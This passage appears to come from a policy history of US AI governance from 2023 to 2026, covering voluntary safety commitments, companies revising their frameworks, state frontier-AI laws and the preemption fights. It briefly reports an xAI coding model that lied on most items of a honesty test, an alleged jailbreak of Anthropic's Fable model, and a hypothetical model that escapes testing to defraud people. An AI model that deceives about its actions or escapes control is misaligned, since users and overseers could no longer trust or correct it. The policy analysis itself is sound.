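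Furchtgott-Roth and Arner were most alarmed by a Washington Post report that an unnamed FTC official had said the agency might treat a departure from the commitments as a deceptive practice. They objected that the FTC was not a party to the agreement and that Congress had given it no authority to regulate the agreement's subject. If AI needed regulation, they wrote, Congress should pass a law with careful instructions for an agency.

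The first part of this objection is weak because the FTC can pursue a company for misleading people about a promise even if the agency was not a party to it, as its 2012 case against Google over the advertising networks' code had shown. The second part is stronger because the commitments used broad language and had no deadlines or reporting requirements. A company could not easily know when it was breaking them, and the FTC would have struggled to prove a violation.

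Thierer's April study had treated this kind of enforcement as a useful backstop for soft law. Free-market writers therefore disagreed about whether the government should be able to hold a company to a voluntary code. Thierer thought enforcement after the fact allowed officials to leave companies alone beforehand, while Furchtgott-Roth and Arner saw it as a way for officials to regulate without asking Congress.

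The sceptics' case gained some support on 30 October 2023, when President Biden signed an executive order that required developers of the most powerful models to report on their training and safety tests. Sharing information with the government, voluntary in July, was now partly compulsory. Thierer, writing for R Street, responded that heavy-handed administrative intervention could damage American competitiveness. President Trump revoked the order in January 2025, but the voluntary commitments stayed in place.

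Cato's most direct endorsement of a voluntary AI agreement came in 2026, when Londono (2026), in *The Joint Commitment on Frontier AI Is an Innovative Solution*, called that September's accord "in many ways a positive step" but noted that it left questions open.

### Andreessen's objection to restraint

Some opponents of AI regulation also disliked voluntary restraint. Marc Andreessen, whose venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz invests in AI companies, published *The Techno-Optimist Manifesto* in October 2023. He called the precautionary principle deeply immoral, a view many in Thierer's circle might have expressed more mildly. But he also listed "trust and safety", "tech ethics" and "risk management" among the names for what he saw as a long campaign against technology. Companies had adopted many of these practices without any law requiring them to.

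Andreessen's reasoning also applies to restraint that a company chooses. He believed that AI would save lives, for example through better medicine, so "any deceleration of AI will cost lives". He called preventable deaths of this kind a form of murder. If he is right, patients will die waiting for a cure whether a company or an agency causes the delay.

Thierer and Watney had made a similar calculation for driverless cars, but they used it to argue against government approval. Thierer is mainly concerned with who decides, so he leaves companies free to be as cautious as they like, whereas Andreessen is mainly concerned with speed. Andreessen's argument counts the deaths that delay might cause but not the deaths that a dangerous model might cause, so it cannot show whether a particular pause would lead to more deaths or fewer.

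### The Seoul commitments

Anthropic published the first frontier safety framework, its Responsible Scaling Policy, in September 2023. OpenAI followed in December with its Preparedness Framework, and Google DeepMind in May 2024. That month the British and South Korean governments held an AI summit in Seoul, where sixteen companies agreed to the Frontier AI Safety Commitments. The signatories included most of the leading American developers, Mistral from France, Samsung and Naver from South Korea, and the Chinese company Zhipu.

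Each company promised to publish a safety framework for severe risks before the next summit, in Paris in February 2025. The framework would set thresholds at which a risk became intolerable, and explain how the company would keep its models below them and what it would do if a model came too close. If no safeguard could keep the risk below the threshold, the company would not develop or deploy the model. The companies also promised to be open about how they carried this out, except where openness would increase risk or reveal sensitive commercial information to an unreasonable degree.

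These commitments were better designed than the White House commitments. They focused on severe risks and included a deadline and a document that anyone could look for. But the companies set the thresholds themselves and judged whether they had crossed them. They could also change their approach if they explained why.

Several companies missed the deadline or published very little. The Midas Project, an AI industry watchdog, graded the sixteen signatories and gave none of them more than a B-minus and six of them an F, according to Journal of Cyber Policy's *New Report from The Midas Project Finds AI Companies Fell Short*. Four more companies later joined the commitments. METR, a non-profit that tests AI models, reported in its review *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025) that twelve companies had published a policy by December 2025, including ten of the original sixteen.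 IBM, Mistral, Samsung and Zhipu were among the original signatories missing from METR's list.

Ten out of sixteen is a higher participation rate than NHTSA got for its driverless car assessments, and the ten included the companies with the most advanced American models. The commitments probably deserve some credit, since only a few companies had a framework before Seoul, but a published framework shows only that a company has made a promise.

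### Scoring the White House promises

In July 2024, a year after the first White House announcement, Transformer's *AI companies are falling short on their promises to the White House* called compliance "patchy". MIT Technology Review asked the original seven companies what they had done, and six replied. The magazine found progress on red-teaming and marking AI-generated content, but less on sharing information and letting outsiders report problems.

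The most thorough assessment, *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (Wang, Huang and colleagues, 2025), divided the eight commitments into 30 indicators based on their wording. For the promise to secure model weights, for example, the indicators included whether the company described its cybersecurity practices, had a programme to detect insider threats, and restricted access to the weights to staff who needed it. A company got one point for each indicator it met, with no partial credit.

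The researchers looked only at what the sixteen companies had published by the end of 2024. Two of them independently scored every company on every indicator and agreed on about 76 percent of the 480 decisions. The whole team discussed the rest. Much of the disagreement came from the vague wording of the commitments, which companies could also reasonably have understood differently.

The average score was 53 percent. OpenAI scored highest, with 83 percent, followed by Anthropic with 80, Google with 77 and Microsoft with 73. Apple, which had signed only five months before the cut-off, came last with 13 percent. The six members of the Frontier Model Forum took the top six places and averaged 74 percent, while the other ten companies averaged 41. Some of that gap is unsurprising, because several of the ten did little work on frontier models and had signed promises that did not fit their business.

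Companies did best on identifying AI-generated content, averaging 92 percent. The figure is inflated because half of the companies made no models that produced sound or images and had nothing to label. The eight that did averaged 84 percent, still higher than the average for any other commitment. Most of these eight had joined a common technical standard. This fits Thierer's view that soft law works best on technical questions.

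Companies scored worst on securing model weights, averaging about 17 percent. Eleven companies scored zero and none met all three indicators. (The paper also gives an average of 22.9 percent, which is too high to match the individual scores.) This gap is troubling because anyone who steals a model's weights can run it without the developer's safeguards. Only OpenAI and Anthropic got credit for sharing non-public information with the government, because they had agreed to let the US AI Safety Institute test their models. Every company reported its models' capabilities, which also helps companies market them.

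A zero meant that Wang and colleagues found no public evidence, so a company could have kept its promise privately. That matters most for security, where publishing too much detail could help a thief. In other ways the scoring was generous, because they gave points for a helpful step even if the company also did things that worked against it. Meta got credit for protecting children because it worked with child safety groups, although encryption on its platforms prevents the detection of some abuse.

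The FTC's website surveys also relied on what companies published, but the FTC repeated them and so could measure change. There is no matching score for AI companies from before July 2023, and some of them were already red-teaming their models by then, so the study cannot show how much the commitments changed what companies did. The researchers recommended that future agreements require each company to report, perhaps six months after signing, what it had done to fulfil each promise.

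### Revising and reinterpreting the frameworks

The safety frameworks promised at Seoul matter most when following them would delay a valuable product. Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI), a Washington advocacy group that wants binding federal rules, reviewed developers' records in the summer of 2026. ARI's *The Path for Federal Frontier AI Governance* concluded that each of the three leading developers, Anthropic, Google and OpenAI, had "walked back or worked around its own safety commitments" in the previous two years. In August, ARI's *Responsible Innovation at the Frontier* (2026) blamed a system in which developers could revise their commitments "at will".

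ARI was arguing for a statute. The Midas Project shared ARI's concern and published the details company by company, along with the companies' explanations. Gallagher's article for the group, *AI companies are testing the limits of their own safety commitments*, describes cases that differ a good deal in seriousness.

In February 2026, OpenAI released GPT-5.3-Codex, a coding model and the first it had rated "High" for cybersecurity capability. Critics said that under the Preparedness Framework this rating required safeguards against misalignment, meaning a model's pursuit of goals its developers did not intend. OpenAI acknowledged that its measures might not appear to meet the standard, but said the wording was ambiguous and that it had meant the safeguards to apply only if a model could also act independently over long periods. It also said it had no robust way to measure that ability. Steven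 Adler, a former OpenAI safety researcher, thought the wording was clear, but OpenAI had the final say on what its own rule meant.

Google's case concerned Deep Think, a mode in which its Gemini model spends longer on hard problems. An update that February scored 84.6 percent on ARC-AGI-2, a test of abstract reasoning on which Gemini 3 Pro had scored 31.1. Google's framework calls for new evaluations when an update materially improves performance. A spokesperson said that Deep Think ran on the older Gemini 3 Pro and that the earlier evaluations applied, but added that Google had done further safety tests before launch. A week later Google released Gemini 3.1 Pro with its own report, and Gallagher inferred that Deep Think had been running on the new model. If so, Google may well have tested the model, but the public could not see the results for a week.

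The clearest breach was by xAI, Elon Musk's AI company. In August 2025 it published a framework under which it would deploy a model only if the model lied less than half the time on a test called MASK. About a week later it released a coding model that had lied 71.9 percent of the time. The company said the limit did not apply to coding models. That is a poor excuse, because a coding agent takes actions on a computer and can do damage if it misreports them. A later model, Grok 4.1 Thinking, just met the limit at 49 percent.

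OpenAI had also changed its rules openly. Since April 2025, its framework has allowed it to adjust its safeguards if a rival releases a high-risk model without comparable protection. OpenAI said it would first confirm that the risks had changed, announce the adjustment publicly and keep its own safeguards stronger than the rival's. The policy is candid about competition, but it means that a less careful developer can cause OpenAI to weaken its promises.

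### Anthropic's pause pledge

Anthropic's change was the most important, because its framework had contained the strongest promise. Under the original Responsible Scaling Policy, the company would pause if a model reached a dangerous capability before the matching safeguards were ready. Anthropic dropped that commitment in Version 3.0, published in February 2026, in favour of what Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* described as more flexible responses.

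Explaining the decision, Anthropic's chief scientist, Jared Kaplan, told TIME that it made no sense to make unilateral commitments while competitors were "blazing ahead". Holden Karnofsky, who had helped design the original policy, said the rule had created "an enormous amount of pressure to declare our systems lack relevant capabilities", because admitting to a capability could force a ruinous delay. He did not think this pressure had led Anthropic to make unreasonable judgments.

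Karnofsky's point matters for the design of voluntary codes because a strict rule can make a company less honest with itself if the same company measures the danger and pays for the delay. The nuclear industry could use inspectors from other utilities because the utilities seldom competed, but AI developers compete directly. In July 2024, policy researchers Dominik Hermle and Anton Leicht had predicted that companies would discard voluntary safety policies when they became inconvenient, because investors would not tolerate safety promises that reduced their returns.

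Making promises legally enforceable also gave companies a reason to promise less, as it had with websites' privacy policies. When California began requiring large developers to publish safety frameworks and follow them, Anthropic, which had supported the law, wrote a separate document to comply with it. Gallagher reported that this document was much thinner than the company's Responsible Scaling Policy, which stayed voluntary.

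Outside experts who grade AI companies on safety for the Future of Life Institute, which organised the 2023 letter asking for a pause, found the same trend. In July 2026 they found that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had all weakened or dropped earlier commitments to pause, according to Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026). Anthropic still ranked first, with a C-plus, ahead of OpenAI and Google DeepMind with a C. The institute's *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (2026) asked Anthropic to restore its pause commitment, but praised the company's framework for its detail and its commitment to outside audits.

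The following month OpenAI did hold back, introducing new safety practices after it found that its forthcoming model, Astra, posed potentially critical cybersecurity risks, according to Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026). It also announced a two-week pause in some of its reinforcement learning, a stage of training that rewards a model for good results. Altman wrote that the company had always said it would act if capabilities outpaced safety work. A few days earlier, Anthropic had said that it did not need to pause its own most capable models if it followed the safeguards in a 186-page report.

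OpenAI's decision is evidence for voluntary restraint, because the company delayed work on a valuable model while a close competitor carried on. It also shows that the written frameworks did little to help outsiders predict what a company would do. Anthropic had made the firmest promise to pause but withdrew it, while OpenAI slowed down despite having given itself more room to adjust. Each company assessed the danger for itself and decided how much caution it required.

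## 2025 to spring 2026: a federal statute to protect voluntary governance

Thierer had usually presented soft law as an answer to legislatures that could not keep up. In 2025 he faced the opposite problem, as state legislators introduced more than 900 AI bills in the first three months, compared with 743 in all of 2024. Some of these bills addressed the same issues as the developers' voluntary frameworks. He responded by asking Congress to block new AI laws by statute.

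### The learning period

In *How a Learning Period Moratorium Can Address Premature Artificial Intelligence Regulation*, Thierer (2025) told a House working group on data privacy in April that he preferred a statute preempting state and local rules that interfere with interstate commerce in AI. He doubted that Congress could soon agree on what such a statute should cover, so he offered a simpler alternative, which R Street had first proposed in 2024. Under this "learning period moratorium", Congress would bar certain new AI rules, including federal ones, for a limited time.

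Small companies and developers of open-source models, which others can use and modify, could grow before facing compliance costs. Officials and experts would have time to find out which problems needed regulation. At a minimum, Thierer wanted to stop states from regulating the power or capabilities of frontier models. California's legislature had passed such a bill, SB 1047, in 2024, but Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it. Because states were defining key terms differently, Thierer also wanted to block laws like Colorado's, which aimed to prevent AI systems from discriminating in "consequential decisions" such as hiring.

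Existing law would still apply during the pause. Thierer listed laws against unfair and deceptive practices, civil rights law, product recalls and lawsuits under the common law, the rules that judges develop case by case. For everything else, he relied on multistakeholder negotiations and on consensus standards that participants could revise as the technology changed.

He cited two precedents. The Internet Tax Freedom Act of 1998 stopped state and local governments from imposing multiple or discriminatory taxes on electronic commerce, and a 2004 law limited federal regulation of commercial human spaceflight. The first was originally set to last three years and the second eight. Congress repeatedly extended both, made the tax law permanent in 2016, and most recently extended the spaceflight law to 2028, so a learning period can last much longer than its supporters first suggest.

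The spaceflight law is also much narrower than Thierer's proposal. It restricts rules that protect the people on board, who must be told the risks and agree to them in writing. The FAA still licenses launches to protect people on the ground, and it can restrict a design that has already caused a serious injury. Someone whose hospital shuts down after an AI-assisted cyberattack is like a person on the ground, because they never agreed to the risk.

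A learning period also requires a way to gather information. NHTSA got systematic information about automated-vehicle crashes only after it ordered companies to report them. Thierer's April comments proposed no similar reporting duty for AI developers.

### Congress refuses twice

House Republicans put a ten-year moratorium on state AI regulation into the 2025 budget bill, which the House passed by a single vote in May. In the Senate, the sponsors tied the moratorium to federal broadband money. Republican senators Marsha Blackburn and Ted Cruz agreed on a five-year version with more exceptions, which Thierer supported, but Blackburn soon backed out. Many Republican governors opposed the moratorium as an intrusion on the states. On 1 July the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove it.

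Thierer returned to Congress in September 2025 with a more selective plan. In *Adam Thierer Testimony, Hearing on “AI at a Crossroads”*, Thierer (2025) told a House Judiciary subcommittee that Congress could try the moratorium again or preempt particular kinds of state law, and he listed state rules on frontier developers and their models first. Under his plan, NIST, which publishes the voluntary AI Risk Management Framework, would oversee the safety and security of frontier models together with its Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the Trump administration's new name for the US AI Safety Institute. Congress could give both bodies more money and authority.

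Next on his list were state laws that required audits or impact assessments for bias while a system was in development. States could still punish harmful uses of AI under their general laws and set policy for their own schools, police and elections. NIST and CAISI would run a standing working group, much like the one he had proposed in 2023, to settle common definitions and other matters that Congress had not preempted.

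Thierer then conceded that Congress could consider "light-touch" federal rules on AI safety at the same time, including transparency requirements or tailored liability rules. The April comments had not included this concession. He was therefore willing to accept some hard law for frontier developers if it was federal and replaced the states' rules.

House Republican leaders tried again in November, when they considered adding preemption to the annual defence bill, according to *Moratoriums and Federal Preemption of State Artificial Intelligence Laws Pose Serious Risks* (Alvarez, 2025), a critical report for the left-leaning Center for American Progress. They gave up in early December after other Republicans objected, as Belanger (2025) reported in *Republicans drop Trump-ordered block on state AI laws from defense bill*.

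President Trump then acted alone, ordering the attorney general on 11 December to form a task force whose "sole responsibility" was to challenge state AI laws in court. The order also made states with "onerous" AI laws ineligible for some federal broadband money. Alan Butler, who runs the Electronic Privacy Information Center, replied that a president has no authority to eliminate state laws, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026). The order left every state law in force until a court or Congress overrode it.

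### California turns the frameworks into a duty

Five days before Thierer's September testimony, the California Senate gave final approval to another frontier AI bill, SB 53, by 29 votes to 8, according to LegiScan's *CA SB53*. Future of Privacy Forum's *California’s SB 53* reports that Newsom signed it on 29 September and presented it as a model for other states while there was no comprehensive federal framework.

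SB 53 is lighter than the bill Newsom had vetoed. Its main duties fall on developers that have trained a model with more than 10<sup>26</sup> computing operations and earn more than $500 million a year. Each must write, publish and follow a frontier safety framework. In it, the developer must explain how it tests for catastrophic risk, what thresholds it uses, how it reduces the risk and how it protects its model weights. The law defines a catastrophic risk as one that could contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in damage, in a single incident. Developers must also describe how they use national and international standards and industry best practices, so the statute draws directly on soft law.

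A company may revise its framework, but it must publish and explain any important change within 30 days. It must report critical safety incidents to the state and may not punish employees who warn about catastrophic risks. The attorney general can seek penalties of up to $1 million for a violation.

Under the law, each company still decides for itself how dangerous a model must be before it holds the model back, and the state requires the company to follow what it has published. California took the same approach to websites in 2003, when it passed a law requiring them to post a privacy policy and comply with it. Neither law stops a company from promising little, and Anthropic's thin compliance document shows that this could happen.

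New York's legislature had passed the Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act in June 2025, and Governor Kathy Hochul signed it that December. The act requires developers to report serious safety incidents within 72 hours. Legislators later amended it. Illinois then passed its Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act, which closely follows the amended RAISE Act and California's law. Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) describes the three laws as sharing a "core regulatory template".

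Illinois requires large developers to hire an independent auditor every year to check their compliance, a requirement the other two states considered and dropped. According to Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI*, the audits begin in January 2028, a year after the rest of the law takes effect, and penalties are up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones. The audits provide the outside inspection that Responsible Care lacked in its first decade. But the developer chooses and pays the auditor, so Illinois will need some way to detect lenient ones.

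*Toward a Federal Framework*, from the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a Washington think tank, compared nine documents on frontier AI. They included these three laws, the European Union's code of practice, the Seoul commitments and a proposal Anthropic had written for legislators. In all nine, developers were expected to write a safety framework, publish it, assess their models' risks and reduce them. The strictest state bills had failed. The ones that became law resembled what leading companies already did voluntarily, which legislators could use as a template.

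### The mandate, the states and the charge of capture

Thierer objected to the state mandate. He did not criticise developers for publishing frameworks, and he wanted federal bodies to oversee the same risks. He told the subcommittee that state officials lack the technical expertise and classified intelligence available to federal officials. He also argued that a law in one large state affects the whole country, because companies everywhere have to meet the strictest standard. States with lighter rules then cannot test them, which defeats the usual argument that states are laboratories for policy.

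The point about expertise is a good one, because judging whether a model could help someone build a biological weapon may require secret information. But SB 53 leaves that judgment to the developer, so California's officials need much less expertise than a licensing agency would. The complaint about clashing definitions fits the discrimination laws better than the frontier laws, which are largely copied from one another. Levi, Ridgway and colleagues (2026), in *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law*, still count Illinois as part of an emerging patchwork, and the audit requirement partly supports that view.

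Other market-oriented commentators were milder about SB 53. Dean Ball, a former Mercatus researcher who had just stepped down as a White House AI adviser, wrote in August 2025 that the bill's drafters had shown restraint and some respect for technical reality. Collin McCune, who runs government affairs at Andreessen Horowitz, said the law had thoughtful provisions for start-ups but objected that it regulated how companies develop AI. McCune wanted government to regulate harmful uses instead, a distinction Thierer also draws.

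The sharpest attack came from David Sacks, the White House adviser on AI and cryptocurrency. Anthropic had endorsed SB 53 three weeks before Newsom signed it. In October Jack Clark, one of Anthropic's founders, published an essay describing both his hope for AI and his fear of it. Sacks replied on X that Anthropic was "running a sophisticated regulatory capture strategy based on fear-mongering", and blamed it for a frenzy of state regulation that he said was hurting start-ups. Regulatory capture occurs when companies shape regulation to serve themselves, often at the expense of smaller rivals.

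Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, answered a week later. He said the company preferred a single federal standard and had supported SB 53 because Congress had not passed one. The law exempted companies with less than $500 million in annual revenue from its main duties, and he said harming start-ups would make no sense because many were Anthropic's customers. He also listed policies on which Anthropic and the administration agreed.

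The revenue threshold is a strong but incomplete answer to the charge that SB 53 was designed to crush start-ups. The law's heaviest duties fall on Anthropic and its largest competitors, but later legislators can lower the threshold, and a law that copies a company's existing practice costs that company less than it costs a rival without one. Still, the companies most exposed to that cost disadvantage were big ones such as xAI and Meta. Sacks's accusation was also about Anthropic's motives, but a company can support a reasonable law out of self-interest.

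### Ball's licensed private overseers

In *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence*, Ball (2025) had already proposed a different way to give private governance legal support. He was less optimistic than Thierer about existing law. He thought that policing harmful uses would not be enough for frontier models, which may show new and dangerous capabilities before society is prepared for them. He also thought a single government regulator would adapt too slowly.

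Ball also did not want to leave the matter to tort law, under which injured people can sue for compensation. He did not object to lawsuits against a developer whose model escaped from a test and defrauded people, but he was concerned about liability for harm that customers cause by misusing a model. He imagined a world in which people had the minds of apes until someone found a spring whose water gave them human intelligence, and asked whether the seller of the water should be liable for everything the drinkers did afterwards. American law does not usually hold a telephone company responsible for fraud that callers commit.

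He also had practical complaints. Most tort cases end in dismissal or settlement, so they establish few facts and little precedent. By most estimates, victims receive only about half of the money awarded, and the rest goes to lawyers and other costs. A single bad ruling could set back the American industry while it competed with China.

His alternative has seven parts:

1. A legislature creates a commission to license private overseers, which must show technical competence and independence from the industry.
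2. Developers can choose to join an overseer, which publishes standards for safety and security and audits each developer about once a year.
3. A developer that meets the standards gets a certificate, which protects it from tort claims over other people's misuse of its models.
4. The commission periodically audits the overseers and decides whether to renew their licences.
5. A developer loses the protection for conduct that is reckless, deceitful or grossly negligent.
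6. An overseer can withdraw the protection from a developer that does not comply.
7. The commission can revoke the licence of a negligent overseer, such as one that ignores violations.

Ball wanted several overseers to compete on cost and method, and some might specialise in areas such as open-source models or robotics. Developers may all choose the most lenient overseer, and his main safeguard against this is a collective penalty. If an overseer loses its licence, every developer it certified loses protection, including those that did nothing wrong, so developers that share a lax overseer would be exposed to each other's mistakes.

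Nuclear utilities had a similar reason to watch each other, while the websites that paid TRUSTe did not. But a commission might hesitate to use such a blunt penalty, especially against an overseer that had certified most of the leading developers. Ball intended the penalty only for serious misconduct, so the commission would have to rely on routine audits to address smaller lapses.

He also worried that the overseers might not be independent, because many people qualified to work for them would come from AI companies and might own shares in those companies. He suggested making staff sell such shares, keeping recent industry employees off the overseers' boards and limiting the proportion of staff from the industry. The commission would have no broad power to write its own rules, which Ball thought would keep politicians from steering the overseers towards unrelated goals.

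The scheme depends on developers valuing the protection, and a developer that expects to win misuse cases anyway has little reason to accept an auditor. Victims of misuse would also lose a possible source of compensation. Ball suggested that legislators could limit the protection to incidents below, for example, $500 million in property damage, or replace it with a presumption that a certified developer had taken reasonable care, which a victim could try to disprove. He acknowledged that weaker protection would probably attract fewer developers.

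Ball's scheme falls between hard and soft law. Private bodies would write the standards and nobody would have to join, but a statute would create the reward for joining and a public commission could take it away. Thierer's usual combination of voluntary codes and later lawsuits includes no such commission.

### Voluntary standards as the second-best option

In *Taking Standards Seriously*, a law review article from the University of Pennsylvania, Mueller and Yoo (2025) asked for less from the state. They recommended voluntary consensus standards, which companies, researchers and civil society groups develop together in specialised organisations. Like Thierer, they called their preferred method "second-best". They argued that no real institution is fast, expert, democratic and cheap to enforce all at once, so it is a mistake to reject standards for falling short of an ideal that regulation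 also fails to reach.

They distinguished standards from the ethical principles that had multiplied since 2016. A principle might be that a system should be robust, while a standard would specify how to test its robustness. They wanted common methods for testing models, a common format for disclosing training data and known limits, and a common procedure for reporting flaws to developers. Other standards would cover management, such as how a company responds when a system fails.

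They draw on earlier technologies to argue that the market should choose standards. Many people once expected Bluetooth to connect devices to local networks, but Wi-Fi won because it was faster and had a longer range. In the 1990s Tim Berners-Lee and other web developers, tired of slow debates at the Internet Engineering Task Force, left and founded the World Wide Web Consortium. A regulator that had picked a winner early might have picked the wrong one, and binding rules take time to change.

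The market rewards a good networking standard because users notice at once when a device will not connect, but they cannot easily tell if a developer has properly tested whether a model would help with cyberattacks. Mueller and Yoo recognised this problem, noting that standards against algorithmic bias, for example, may cost a company money without any immediate return. They also accepted that companies might move to whichever organisation wrote the weakest standards.

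They replied that a company ignoring a widely accepted standard may find it harder to show in court that it took reasonable care, and that one that leaves an open process to adopt a weaker standard risks public anger. They also argued that government may step in with binding rules if voluntary efforts are plainly inadequate, which gives companies a reason to do better. They considered a credible threat of such rules one of the government's most effective tools.

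The reply about public anger is doubtful, because the companies in the facial recognition talks carried on after the privacy advocates left. The reply about court cases is better, because court cases give a standard some legal weight without making it compulsory. The threat of regulation has worked elsewhere, but free-market writers disagree about it. Mueller and Yoo compared their approach to Tim Wu's defence of agency threats, which Brito had called dangerous to the rule of law.

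Mueller and Yoo also acknowledged problems with the organisations that already write AI standards. The International Organization for Standardization and the International Electrotechnical Commission admit participants only through national bodies, so independent experts and civil society groups cannot join directly. Their basic standard for managing AI costs 199 Swiss francs to read. Mueller and Yoo suggested paying poorly funded groups to take part and said much work remained.

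Their article mostly compares voluntary standards with traditional regulation, in which officials specify what a company must do. SB 53 hardly fits that description. The California law lets a developer change its testing methods without waiting for a regulator, so the worry about freezing technology in place applies less to it.

### A binding law to keep governance voluntary

Supporting voluntary governance is consistent with asking for a federal statute to protect it, because a preemption law binds governments and leaves companies free to experiment. The First Amendment is likewise a binding law that keeps speech free. Thierer argues that the Constitution gives Congress the job of removing barriers that states put in the way of interstate commerce, and that Congress did this for the internet in the 1990s. He never opposed all hard law, and he had been asking officials to repeal restrictive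 rules for years.

But his history of the 1990s is selective. The Internet Tax Freedom Act blocked certain taxes and left states free to protect consumers in other ways. California's 2003 law on privacy policies applied to websites across the country, and American internet companies kept growing.

The harder problem is that preemption could weaken the voluntary system itself. Mueller and Yoo count on the threat of regulation to make companies adopt demanding standards, and Thierer has written that soft law often develops in the shadow of hard law. A ten-year moratorium would have removed the states' part of that threat. Thierer's version would also have paused some new federal rules, and he had long predicted that Congress would do little about AI. Companies would still have worried about their reputations and existing liability, but they would have had much less reason to fear a new law.

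By the spring of 2026, even developers' liability was in question. On 20 March the White House recommended a "minimally burdensome national standard". Congress would preempt state laws on AI developers' liability, protect developers from some lawsuits and create no new rule-making agency, according to Bloomberg Government's *Trump AI Framework Would Preempt State Laws* (2026). Ball had proposed protecting developers in return for their accepting an overseer. Protection without that condition would give them much of the same benefit, and so remove the main reason to join a scheme like his.

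States also produce information that Congress could use. CSIS argues that they served as test beds, since their heaviest proposals failed and more moderate ones survived. Colorado replaced its AI law in May 2026 with one based mainly on giving people notice, before any court had ruled on challenges from xAI and the Justice Department. The Electronic Privacy Information Center complained that the new version removed important safety and testing requirements. Thierer could reasonably reply that Colorado's governor had asked Congress for a national approach on the day he signed the original, and that companies had spent two years preparing for rules that never took effect.

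In July 2026 the Federal Trade Commission tried another approach, asking for comments on a policy statement under which federal law would implicitly preempt a law like Colorado's where the two conflicted. A policy statement is a form of guidance, so the agency was using soft law against a state's hard law. Free-market critics of "regulatory dark matter" had long objected to agencies using guidance in place of legislation.

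A statute would settle the matter more securely, but passing one required growing concessions. Andy Jung of the libertarian-leaning group TechFreedom concluded in *Compromise Necessary but Not Sufficient for AI Preemption* (2026), an article for the Washington Legal Foundation, that preemption would need support from both parties. Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) reported that Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, had released a draft in June that would override state laws for only three years. By September, Stan (2026) reported in *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*, Senate negotiators were pairing preemption with a legal duty of care for AI companies and a federal power to block unsafe models. A power to block a model before release is close to the licensing that Thierer had opposed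 in 2023.

Obernolte and Trahan's later bill, the FRONTIER Act, would bar states from imposing new duties on AI developers for risk transparency, outside audits and incident reporting, which are the main subjects of the California, New York and Illinois laws. But in November Trahan called for "floor preemption", under which developers would have to meet a national minimum, while more protective state laws would survive and states such as California could continue to set stricter rules. By the end of that month, Congress had still passed nothing, and Democrats were about to take control of the House.

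## 2026: government testing and the White House accord

While Congress argued over preemption, the Trump administration set up a voluntary testing scheme. In June 2026 the president issued Executive Order 14409, directing a group of officials led by the National Security Agency (NSA) to write a framework for examining frontier models. Developers would give the government access to a model for up to thirty days before releasing it (De Mooy 2026, *Five Questions the US Government Should Answer*).

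The order stated that it did not create a licensing or vetting requirement. As written, it resembled what Thierer had suggested to Congress the previous September, since he wanted federal experts to oversee frontier models and had always opposed licences. But he wanted NIST and CAISI in charge. NIST publishes its standards, whereas the NSA does most of its work in secret. Stan (2026) reported in *US in talks with AI companies over voluntary standards for new models* that by early July officials were negotiating with AI companies over voluntary standards for releasing advanced models.

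### Two interrupted releases

On 9 June Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 to the public and was also widening access to Mythos, another of its most capable models. The White House responded with export controls that barred foreign nationals from using either model. Such controls normally restrict the sale of sensitive technology abroad, but American law can also treat giving controlled technology to a foreigner inside the country as an export, so the ban also covered foreign nationals living in the United States. Anthropic said the ban was so complex to enforce that the company had to shut the models down.

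Londoño (2026) reconstructed the dispute for the Cato Institute in *The White House’s Approach to Frontier AI*. Another company had claimed that users could jailbreak Fable, or get around its safeguards. Anthropic said it had already tested the model with government officials, who had assured it that the model was safe. The government gave verbal evidence to justify the controls, but no report of an expert evaluation. Anthropic had to negotiate in private to get the controls lifted, and the public learned about the alleged jailbreak from the press. Fable returned some weeks later with new safeguards that passed users' requests to weaker models more often.

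OpenAI's GPT-5.6 also came out late, reportedly because the White House had asked OpenAI to delay it. When Londoño wrote on 17 July, the public still did not know what had made either company's model too dangerous to release, or what would have made it safe enough.

### "A licensing system in disguise"

Londoño called the arrangement "a licensing system in disguise". Under a licensing system, the government examines a product before its release and can block it. He argued that the White House now had both powers in practice. The testing was "technically voluntary", but a company that displeased the administration could face export controls or a formal designation as a risk to the government's supply chain.

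Londoño also thought it was in some ways worse than an open licensing system. He called heavy-handed approval processes like that of the Food and Drug Administration, the usual model for licensing AI, "deeply flawed" and warned that an AI equivalent would punish companies the government disliked. But an agency set up by Congress must decide on technical grounds tied to specific risks, publish its reasons, and let companies and scientists criticise or appeal against its decisions. Congress also defines the agency's powers. Anthropic had none of these protections. It had no published standard to meet, no warning that the government might use export controls, and no formal way to dispute them.

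Londoño added that the risk of political retaliation is greater for AI than for most products because people use it to write and create. An official who can withhold a chatbot therefore has some power over speech.

The Fable case supports most of this, but not Londoño's claim that companies which refuse the tests will probably face retaliation, because Anthropic had not refused. By its own account it had tested the model with officials and received their assurances, and the government restricted the model anyway. That is arguably a more serious problem for a voluntary scheme, because cooperating did not protect the company. The OpenAI case is weaker evidence, since the company agreed to a request and there is no public record of a threat.

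Whether the informal system was worse than licensing also depends on how one weighs delay against predictability. Fable was unavailable for weeks, while the FDA's target for a standard review of a new drug is ten months after it accepts the application. A true licensing agency would also have held back every frontier model, including those that raised no concerns. A developer might reasonably prefer occasional interference to a queue, but companies and their customers can plan for a queue. Londoño noted that the uncertainty disrupted businesses around the world that relied on these models.

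Free-market critics of informal agency power had been making a similar complaint for years, but their examples mostly involved companies that obeyed to avoid trouble. In the Fable case the government imposed a binding restriction, and it could act quickly because no procedure stood in the way. Thierer considers speed one of soft law's main attractions, but here it helped officials restrict a product before anyone outside could examine their reasons.

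Londoño therefore asked Congress for a statute that would apply only to significant risks, set clear criteria, subject regulators to oversight and leave room for industry to develop the technology. He pointed to the Great American Artificial Intelligence Act, a bill Congress was already considering. This was a libertarian request for hard law, but mainly to restrain the government by limiting officials to demands that developers could know in advance.

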